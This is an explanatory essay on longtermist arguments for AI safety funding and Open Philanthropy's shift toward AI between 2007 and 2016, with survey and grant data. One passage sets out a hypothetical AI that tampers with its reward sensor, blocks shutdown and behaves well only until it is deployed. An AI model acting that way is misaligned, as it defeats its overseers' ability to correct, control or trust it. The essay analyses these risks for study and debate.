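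Other estimates are broadly similar. A survey of 352 leading AI researchers, which Greaves and MacAskill cite, had a median answer of 5 per cent. These researchers weren't chosen for an interest in extinction, so the worry isn't confined to Ord's colleagues, although people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

Longtermists can invest their money and leave a later generation to spend it, an option that Greaves and MacAskill take seriously. This might do more good than spending it now if the danger were centuries away, but a catastrophe in the next few decades could come before such a fund had paid out anything.

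The least certain step is whether money can reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guess that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Together, these figures imply that the $1 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. They then compare spending $100 on AI with other uses of the money, under three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The smallest assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. In the table, the bednet row counts only near-term benefits and the other rows only far-future ones.

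| Expected lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI is the only option that beats bednets in all three columns, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on AI safety work. A sceptic might put the risk at 0.001 per cent and assume that $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of it. On the smallest estimate of the future's size, bednets would then be 25 times as effective. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of beliefs unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious.

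### Counting only people alive today

Someone who gives no weight to unborn generations might still put AI first, if the risk is high enough and close enough. About eight billion people are alive now, and an AI that wiped out humanity would kill them too.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow a rough comparison with bednets. If $1 billion cuts the risk by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 of those eight billion people in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000, at their estimate of $4,000 per life. But if the risk is Ord's 1 in 10 and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the money saves eight million lives in expectation, 32 times as many as bednets. The two options save equally many lives when the risk is about 0.3 per cent.

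This comparison somewhat overstates the case for AI safety. Ord's estimate covers a century, and most people now alive will have died of something else by the end of it. The estimate also includes catastrophes that leave people alive. Bednets, meanwhile, save many small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. So the argument works only if the danger comes within a few decades, and it relies just as heavily on the guess about what $1 billion can do.

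Governments are willing to spend much more to save a life than bednet charities are. US agencies now value a life saved at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's more cautious numbers, $1 billion would save about 3,400 of some 340 million Americans in expectation, at a cost of roughly $300,000 per life. An official could approve that spending without considering people in the far future.

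Bostrom had reached a more modest conclusion in 2003 when he considered the interests of existing people. Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which made preventing extinction very important but not the only thing that mattered.

Bostrom also saw that caring about existing people can be a reason to hurry. If advanced technology could halt ageing, everyone who dies before it arrives loses out because of the delay. Someone who cares only about the living has to weigh the risk that new technology kills them against the risk that they die waiting for it. In Bostrom's account, a utilitarian doesn't face this choice, because for them safety always comes before speed.

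### People who never exist

Bostrom's sum counts a life that never begins as a loss, much like a life cut short. Many people find this odd. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but the fact that later generations would never be born wouldn't add to the loss.

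The view that more happy people always make the world better implies that some vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers have not found a theory that avoids it without creating other problems.

Greaves and MacAskill think longtermists can avoid much of this dispute in the case of AI. After an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, there might still be trillions of people, or conscious machines, living badly. Someone can want their lives to go better without thinking it good to create them. People with a very strict person-affecting view would refuse to compare two futures with different people in them. But climate policy also changes who is born, so they would struggle to explain why we should spare later generations from a hotter planet.

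In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen discusses the popular middle position that creating a happy person is neutral but creating a miserable one is bad. He argues that, with some further assumptions, the long run can still matter overwhelmingly on this view. But longtermists who held it would worry less that the future will be empty and more that it will be terrible.

The argument fails if future wellbeing is discounted by much. If wellbeing counts for even 1 per cent less with each year, a life a thousand years from now is worth less than a 20,000th of a life today, and the far future adds almost nothing to the total. Nearly all moral philosophers reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later, as did 38 per cent of the economists in a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite.

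### Pascal's mugging and cluelessness

Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", published in 2009, describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't be certain that he is lying, so the mugger raises the offer until the reward, multiplied by its tiny probability, is worth more than the wallet. By the rule of expected value, Pascal should then hand it over. The story raises the question of whether Bostrom's own calculation with 10¹⁶ lives works in the same way.

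Greaves and MacAskill give a less playful version, in which one option saves a thousand lives for certain and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The second option has a thousand times the expected value, yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone.

It is hard to say exactly where expected value goes wrong, if it does. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that begins with a guaranteed good outcome. Each gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before and a vastly bigger prize. If every step is an improvement, a minuscule chance of something immense must be better than the guaranteed outcome at the start. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the odds, which also has strange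 consequences. In the thesis, Beckstead called the problem a paradox and offered no solution. He recommended that we go on using our inconsistent principles but "use them tastefully".

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is far higher than the odds that the mugger will pay, but the chance that a particular effort makes the difference can be tiny. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, $1 billion buys a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. People wear cycle helmets to guard against smaller risks than that, since a 35-mile ride carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. But a single donor's $10,000 buys only about a one-in-ten-billion chance, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that we rarely act on odds like that. Barrett and Schmidt argue in *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022) that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals. If they are right, longtermists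 have a reason to work through governments.

It is also hard to predict what our actions will do. Even a shopping trip changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Greaves has argued that in everyday decisions these effects plausibly cancel out. For all we know, the trip is as likely to lead to the birth of a saint as of a tyrant, so we can ignore both possibilities.

The effects of deliberate attempts to shape the future don't cancel out as completely. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have known how valuable science would become and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Modern longtermists could be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision can be reasonable given what people know at the time. They think it "overly pessimistic" to suppose that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to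 succeed, and add that uncertainty is a reason to fund more research.

This reply seems a little hasty for AI. Safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, and warning governments about a powerful technology may make them want to have it first. If we can't tell whether a project makes catastrophe slightly more or slightly less likely, the size of the future doesn't help us decide, because multiplying by 10¹⁶ increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit. Greaves and MacAskill count cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with tiny probabilities and their cost estimates.

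### Thorstad on the numbers

The philosopher David Thorstad is probably the most persistent critic of these calculations. He also edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by both supporters and critics, with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. In a series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing risk, starting with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives.

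Bostrom assumes in his calculation that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will last for a billion years. But if the risk this century is as high as Ord believes, it is unclear why the next century would be any safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect to last about five centuries in all. With a billion people in each, that comes to 5 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save about 50 lives rather than a hundred million.

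A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog reaches a similar result with a more generous model, in which later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. If *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk in each, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv/r*. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, eliminating this century's risk is worth five times the value of a single century, which is large but not astronomical. Oddly, because this value falls as *r* rises, people who think the world is more dangerous should see less value in making this century safer.

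Longtermists can get back to astronomical numbers only if the danger passes. Ord hopes for *existential security*, a future in which risk is low and stays low, and expects that reaching it will take decades of building norms, treaties and institutions. That may happen, but it is another prediction on which the case for the far future depends. The argument from people alive today doesn't depend on it, since a high risk this century makes that argument stronger.

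Thorstad also doubts that AI will improve itself into something vastly smarter than us within months or years. Riley Harris summarises the reasons in Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive. One slow component can hold back a whole system. And more computing power doesn't bring an equal gain in intelligence. Computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, even though the number of transistors on the best chips grew by about that much.

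A commenter on Harris's summary argued that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most jobs and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never thought diminishing returns decisive, but that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and its defenders hadn't supplied any. The idea is harder to dismiss now than when he wrote, because AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves AI. Also, not every AI catastrophe requires a sudden leap. For example, a dictator could entrench a regime with AI that had improved gradually.

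### The "TESCREAL" critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the origins of these ideas. In 2024 they traced the thinking behind AI safety to what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older movements that look forward to enhanced humans, superhuman machines or a future in space.

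*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives a sympathetic account of the argument. Gebru and Torres regard the bundle as a second wave of eugenics because it relies on the first wave's ideas about IQ and intelligence. They also compare it to a religion with a paradise and an apocalypse, and argue that fear of the apocalypse has driven its followers to build powerful AI before anyone else does.

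In 2003 Bostrom looked forward to people living for billions of subjective years "with greatly expanded capacities". Ten years later he wrote that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived.

An argument can be sound even if it came from unattractive ideas. You don't have to be a transhumanist to think that an AI killing eight billion people would be a disaster. The criticism is stronger against the idea of humanity's "potential", because what counts as losing that potential depends on what someone hopes humanity will become.

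Gebru and Torres's defenders also think that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is harming now. Silva and Oduro looked for signs of this in 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to sort them by title and abstract. Safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Some of this gap exists because Silva and Oduro classed papers mainly about discrimination as ethics. The growth of safety research is harder to attribute to their method, but a count of papers can't show whether the money and people behind it would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

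## How Open Philanthropy changed its mind about AI, 2007 to 2016

Holden Karnofsky knew most of these arguments for years before he funded anyone to act on them. In 2007, when he and Elie Hassenfeld were starting GiveWell, he met people who told him about existential risk and about Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He found the subject fascinating but didn't think the Institute deserved donations. In 2016 he made AI a top priority at Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's offshoot. He explained his reasoning at length before and after he changed his mind, so it is unusually easy to follow.

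### An interested sceptic

In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky called it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI, but he declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. He added in the comments that he wasn't convinced any project he had heard of would reduce existential risk by enough to matter, and he worried that supporting one would mean falling for Pascal's mugging. It also bothered him that the arguments for existential risk charities seemed as if they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money.

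Nick Beckstead objected with a comparison to voting. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. He found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could cut existential risk by one in a billion, though he admitted he couldn't show it.

Karnofsky answered that he didn't object to low odds alone. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he had no such figures for the Institute. He used "Pascal's mugging" to describe cases like this, where he couldn't say how low the probability was but was expected to be persuaded by the size of the possible benefit.

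Karnofsky described another reason for his doubts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had felt unqualified to judge the case for AI risk, so he looked at who else believed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed that any important topic has experts, and that if they weren't endorsing the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. The Institute's staff also seemed to think they might build human-level AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else, which added to his doubts.

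In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the Institute's representatives cited the endorsement of Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas and hadn't found one. Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind.

They spoke that May and carried on by email. In the edited record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn put the chance of our dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared safety research to looking for a cure for a terminal disease. Karnofsky thought it was more like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the call and was also sceptical. He suspected the Institute's idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was too vague to apply to whatever actually happened.

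### The Google Maps argument

By then Karnofsky thought he had found the missing counterargument. He tried it out on Tallinn and explained it fully in 2012, in a long critique of the Institute posted on LessWrong.

Karnofsky distinguished between two kinds of software, *tools* and *agents*. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the user that action and its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can, is a tool. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best, and a driver who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it. He thought that nearly all existing software either ran as a tool or easily could, and that very advanced AI should be expected to work the same way.

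If Karnofsky was right, the Institute was preparing for the wrong kind of AI. It wanted to work out a "Friendly" goal for an AI that would act on the world by itself. He put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it. A tool wouldn't need such a goal, and people could use it to study the problem before anyone built an agent. So by encouraging work on agents, the Institute might be making AI more dangerous.

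The other half of the critique, which a LessWrong user reposted for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, was about the Institute itself. Karnofsky argued that such important claims should have won better endorsements if the Institute had presented them well. People had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had never seen either of them agree with the Institute's specific views. He thought its staff believed they were unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show it. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

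Some supporters told Karnofsky the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this as another Pascal's mugging, and noted that Yudkowsky also rejected it. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

### Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser reply

Yudkowsky replied to the tool argument that an instruction like "Just make suggestions - don't do anything!" is only English. A programmer has to turn it into mathematics, which can go wrong in the same ways as an agent's. The user may also be unable to check the plan. If the system recommends a DNA sequence to make a cancer-curing protein, for example, nobody can work out unaided how the protein will fold, so whoever approves the plan has to take it on trust.

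He also denied that tools were the obvious default. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the delay of asking a person would outweigh the benefit. He argued that deciding whether a tool was safer would take the same specialists the Institute hoped to hire.

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, answered most of the other points. He accepted much of the criticism of the organisation and said he had begun fixing the problems before Karnofsky published, partly by following a beginners' guide to running non-profits. He admitted that the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements. He said the Institute didn't need the argument about tiny probabilities, because it thought the chance of a large impact was not tiny. He added that even if the first six teams to build advanced AI were careful enough to make only tools,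 the seventh might make an agent.

Tallinn had made a similar point to Karnofsky by email a year earlier, arguing that a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone connects it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

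Eleven years later, members of the EA Forum discussed the dispute in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* and couldn't agree on who had won. One thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models had become so capable while hardly acting on their own. Another pointed out that if a lab didn't connect its model to the outside world, people on the internet quickly would. AI companies have since built agents that work through long tasks by themselves, so Yudkowsky and Tallinn were closer to right about what people would build. That doesn't settle whether Karnofsky was right that tools would be safer.

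### What changed between 2013 and 2015

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's worries, or were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them. He heard few concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 his team began a brief investigation of its own. By June he guessed that little was being done even though action already had a reasonable chance of helping, and that this inaction was not based on justified confidence that the work could wait.

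That January he also talked at length with his former opponents. In Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), Karnofsky says he is interested in "global catastrophic risks", a broader category than existential risks. Conversations like this convinced him that MIRI's leading staff thought they could argue that their key scenarios had at least a 1 per cent chance of happening, and sometimes at least 10 per cent, rather than relying on minuscule probabilities.

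The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 was the biggest surprise. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics' objections compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents, which made him doubt that it had ever explained their silence.

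Open Philanthropy paused its investigation to wait for a conference on the subject in January 2015. The open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom. But reports from the conference persuaded Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had assumed for years did not exist.

The technology was changing too. In 2011 Karnofsky had told Tallinn that superhuman programs nearly always came from people working out the right method and writing it into the code. A *deep learning* system instead learns its own methods from large amounts of data, and it is very hard to see why it gives the answers it does. That weakened the case for tools, which depended on users being able to inspect the reasoning. Karnofsky also now thought that *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an agent easier to build than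 a tool.

He had also become less suspicious of bold, abstract arguments. When he read history, he was surprised by how often thinkers such as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham had used simple logic to reach conclusions that shocked people at the time and look right today. He thought his social circle had only a minor influence on his change of mind, although he now shared a house with Beckstead, who had come to work for Open Philanthropy.

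### When experts say nothing

Karnofsky decided that no academic field, including computer science, had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI, so he no longer counted researchers' lack of interest as evidence against the idea.

The logic is sound, since astronomers' silence about an asteroid is reassuring only if they have searched that part of the sky. But it applies to AI only if researchers had not examined the risks. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its own circle to discuss its plans, and had spoken to 25 of them by May. Most didn't seem to have spent much time on the risks, which fits Karnofsky's view. But a few prominent researchers who he thought might be very sceptical declined to talk, and they were the people most likely to have the counterarguments he had once expected.

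*Superintelligence* was a better test of whether experts had strong objections they hadn't voiced, because a widely read book should have drawn them out. Karnofsky said it drew out no strong objections, but that conclusion relied on his own judgment of which objections were strong.

AI researchers had also said more about AI risk than he thought. Russell's agreement impressed him in 2014, but Yudkowsky had told him in 2012 that the leading AI textbook, which Russell co-wrote, devoted three and a half pages to AI risk and friendly AI.

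Even if the silence meant nothing, that only removed a reason for doubt. Karnofsky went further and decided to give more weight to arguments that had caught on among effective altruists, since they had thought about the subject longest. This seems riskier, because people rarely spend years studying a danger they don't believe in, so anyone who ranks opinions by the time spent on them will mostly hear from believers. Karnofsky saw this problem and listed the "echo chamber" among his reservations.

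### The case he made in May 2016

Karnofsky published his case for AI in a series of posts. One of them, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), introduced the term *transformative AI* for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would meet this definition if, for example, it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 for about what it would cost to employ people. Transformative AI doesn't have to think like a human or be good at everything.

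Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 per cent. The best survey he could find asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions. Their median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But Karnofsky gave surveys little weight because he thought people answered them without careful thought. He gave just as little weight to the view of Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he could find no systematic argument for it.

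Karnofsky relied mainly on long technical discussions with three researchers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He disclosed that all three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and that they weren't a representative sample. In a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said it had felt "very unhealthy" to base such a large bet on informal conversations and circulating Google Docs. Halfway to 2036, his estimate has held up well, and 10 per cent looks cautious now that AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

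The case itself, in Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

**Importance.** Karnofsky expected AI to do far more good than harm. He worried that a dictator or terrorist might misuse it, and that a powerful system might cause a catastrophe by accident. He used the example of a program that learns to play video games by maximising its score. A much more capable system, operating in the real world, might find that it could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that records the reward and then preventing anyone from switching it off. It might behave well in every test and do this only after its makers deployed it. He thought catastrophic accidents were fairly unlikely because people would take precautions. But he thought the stakes were so high that even a 10 per cent chance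 of transformative AI made the cause more important than anything Open Philanthropy was doing in US policy.

AI research was large and growing, but only a few organisations worked on the risks of AI, and most of them had ties to effective altruism. In 2015 Karnofsky had worried that the cause might stop being neglected just as he came round to it, because the events that convinced him could also have convinced other donors. Elon Musk had paid for most of an AI safety research programme that Open Philanthropy also helped to fund, but by 2016 he was concentrating on OpenAI, a new research company whose backers had pledged $1 billion. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He still considered the cause highly neglected, but conceded that the well-funded AI companies might end up doing all the necessary work.

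**Tractability** had long been his main reservation, because transformative AI might be more than a century away, and by then the methods could be so different that safety research done in 2016 would be useless. He changed his mind because that argument is much weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and because he had learned of technical problems that researchers could start on at once, such as how to stop a system from seizing control of its own rewards. Even if none of that research proved useful, it would train people who could work on the problem later.

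Tractability remained the weakest part of the case. Few projects were ready for funding, so for the first year Karnofsky planned to commit mainly his senior staff's time. By contrast, Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, recently told Robert Wiblin that almost anyone's skills could help make AI go better.

He also warned that the new programme could do harm. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it might slow useful systems that posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. Paying people to study the misuse of AI would give them a reason to attract as much attention as possible, which would make premature regulation more likely. Alarming press coverage could also turn AI researchers against the subject.

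He still saw a role for Open Philanthropy in policy. He thought ill-judged government intervention was already a risk, and he wanted to support institutions that could work out whether and when regulation made sense. He was willing to fund their analysis even if it led them to argue against regulation for the foreseeable future.

### Hits and worldviews

A month before the AI posts, Karnofsky had described the general approach behind them in *Hits-based giving* (2016). Open Philanthropy would support projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. At an event in New York, he compared this approach to venture capital (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A donor makes ten big bets, nine of them fail "miserably and even comically", and the tenth does so well that the whole set is worthwhile. If the ten grants are the same size, the successful one has to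 do at least ten times as much good as an ordinary grant of that size. A donor looking for such successes has to be willing to go against conventional wisdom, and sometimes against expert opinion.

This was a large change for someone who had criticised the Singularity Institute for having no way to test itself against results. But it didn't rely on Pascal's mugging, the argument that even a minuscule chance of an enormous benefit can justify acting, since a one-in-ten chance is far larger than one in a trillion.

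The comparison with venture capital fails because an investor eventually finds out which companies succeeded, whereas if no AI catastrophe happens, a funder may never know whether its grants helped prevent one. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* offered $1,500 to anyone who would study how often such bets succeeded. Coefficient Giving now says it expects many of its grants to do about as well as predicted, some to have no impact, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

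A second principle, *worldview diversification*, kept the funder from spending all its money on AI. A worldview, in this sense, is a set of values and beliefs about evidence that favours one kind of giving, such as proven health programmes for people alive today or speculative work to benefit future generations. Causeartist's *Coefficient Giving* describes the funder as dividing its resources among several such approaches. Without a rule like this, a donor who accepted Bostrom's estimates of the number of future lives would have trouble justifying spending on bednets.

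Dividing the money limits the damage if one worldview is wrong, and lets the funder pay for the best opportunities under each. But the principle doesn't determine how large each share should be, so someone still has to decide how much AI safety is worth compared with fighting malaria. Karnofsky continued to defend both kinds of giving. He thought that someone who cares about future generations could rationally donate to GiveWell's top charities, and that those charities were a highly defensible choice for donors with little time to investigate.

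### Policy grants before AI

Open Philanthropy was already trying to change government policy when it took up AI. In 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn to run its criminal justice grants, according to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the funder. It also had programmes on immigration, land use and macroeconomic stabilisation (how governments and central banks deal with recessions). Its US policy work had considered changes that could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, even when they were unlikely to happen.

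Karnofsky defended funding work on a technology that might be decades away by pointing to Open Philanthropy's immigration and macroeconomic programmes. In both, Open Philanthropy preferred to support groups steadily for years, and chose them more for their leaders and mission than for any immediate plan. He thought philanthropy was especially good at this slow work. The AI programme would follow the same approach, funding independent policy analysis and fellowships to train people who understood both the technology and its risks.

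He had a similar plan for effective altruism itself. Open Philanthropy had previously avoided funding the movement's growth, partly because of the staff time it would take, but Beckstead was now in charge of such grants. Karnofsky argued that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is give open-ended support to people who share the same goals. As an example, he cited *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, a history of how American conservatives built their influence over the law with help from patient donors.

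## How far money, careers and members moved towards AI

When Karnofsky made AI a priority in 2016, most effective altruists still put global poverty first. By 2024 members rated the two causes about equally. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to commit roughly as much to AI in 2026 as to the programmes GiveWell recommends. Global health has lost little of its support, and it receives more money than ever.

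### What members say in surveys

In 2014, the movement's first survey drew answers from 813 people who counted themselves as members. According to the EA Forum's history, 71 per cent supported global poverty as a cause, and 54 per cent supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". People could choose more than one cause, so at least a quarter backed both.

Later surveys used different questions, so it is hard to draw a single trend line. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, respondents had to choose one broad cause, and 41 per cent chose the long-term future, more than chose any other. Because the wording had changed, this figure does not show that support fell from the earlier 54 per cent. When the same respondents rated a longer list of specific causes, global poverty came first, partly because people who cared about the long-term future were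 split between AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other risks.

| Survey | Question | Global poverty and health | AI or the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Which causes do you support? (any number) | 71% | 54% (at least one far-future cause) |
| 2019 | Which one broad cause comes first? | under 41% | 41% (long-term future) |
| 2019 | How high a priority is each cause? | 62% top or near top | 44–49% top or near top (AI) |
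| 2024 | How high a priority is each cause? | about 70% top or near top | about 70% top or near top (AI) |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both surveys used the same kind of five-point scale, from no resources to top priority. AI gained at least 20 points in five years, and global health gained a few. Both causes were already rated highest in 2022, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which drew about 1,850 answers, 35 per cent rated AI a top priority and 30 per cent rated global health one. Climate change, by contrast, received more top-priority answers than AI in 2019, but by 2024 its average rating was the lowest on record.

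In 2019, 42 per cent of 1,944 respondents told Rethink Charity that they had switched causes since joining. Of those who had switched, 53 per cent now favoured the long-term future, which is about 22 per cent of all respondents. Most of the switchers who named their old cause had left global poverty, but 84 per cent of the respondents who still favoured global poverty had never switched.

Members changing their minds may explain only part of the shift. Some newcomers were probably already worried about AI when they joined, and people who disliked the movement's new direction may have left and stopped answering surveys. Rethink Charity could not separate these effects because it had not followed the same people from year to year.

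Members' rating of AI as a cause rose between 2022 and 2024, even though their agreement with longtermism slipped by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. One reader asked Pedersen and Moss whether AI still counted as a longtermist cause, since so many members expected the danger within ten years. The survey team replied that people who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. That doesn't quite settle the question, because the survey labelled those causes "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", which would also attract people concerned only with their own survival. But people who agreed that the very long-term future matters most also tended to rate AI higher, so the longtermist argument still seems to explain much of the priority members give to AI.

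### Who answers

Nobody has a list of the movement's members from which to draw a survey sample. The survey researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that there were between 4,700 and 10,000 members, about 2,300 of them highly engaged. In a 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents wanted 39 per cent of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes and 30 per cent to helping people alive today. Less engaged respondents wanted 30 per cent to go to longtermist causes and 46 per cent to people alive today. A survey that reaches more of the highly engaged members will therefore find more support for AI.

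This pattern fits Gleiberman's "funnel", with poverty at the wide end and AI at the narrow one. It would also appear if people who cared most about poverty gave to GiveWell but had little interest in using the EA Forum.

Men leaned more towards AI in 2019 and women more towards global poverty, mental health, animal welfare and climate change. By 2024 men gave only slightly more to longtermist causes once Pedersen and Moss allowed for age, engagement and other factors. Politics mattered mainly for climate change. In 2019 the odds of rating it highly were 2.8 times as high for people on the left or centre-left as for everyone else. Members of LessWrong had 2.5 times the odds of making AI a top priority. Even so, all the personal characteristics that Rethink Charity tested explained only 2 to 15 per cent of the differences in members' cause preferences.

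### Where the money went

Global health had an even bigger lead in funding. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a member's compilation of public grant records, lists $2.6 billion in funding since 2012, about 63 per cent of it for global health. That share was already falling, and in 2022, when FTX money was flowing into the movement, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3 per cent of the year's funding.

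These totals depend heavily on which grants are counted. The 2022 count left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, including those for criminal justice reform, because they didn't fit the movement's usual causes. Another member extended the count in *Historical EA funding data* (2025) and at first concluded that EA funding had been shrinking since 2022. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared once that money and two more funders were added. A reader noted in a discussion on *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* that Coefficient now lists only selected grants, which will make the next update harder for outsiders.

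Coefficient Giving's own totals are better evidence for recent years. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it put its grants for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of around $650 million.

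For comparison, GiveWell (2026) reported $418 million in grants for 2025, up more than 20 per cent. In July, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecast that the 2026 total would approach or exceed $1 billion.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's AI grants | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Coefficient's grants for all causes | about 650 | over 1,000 | over 2,150 |
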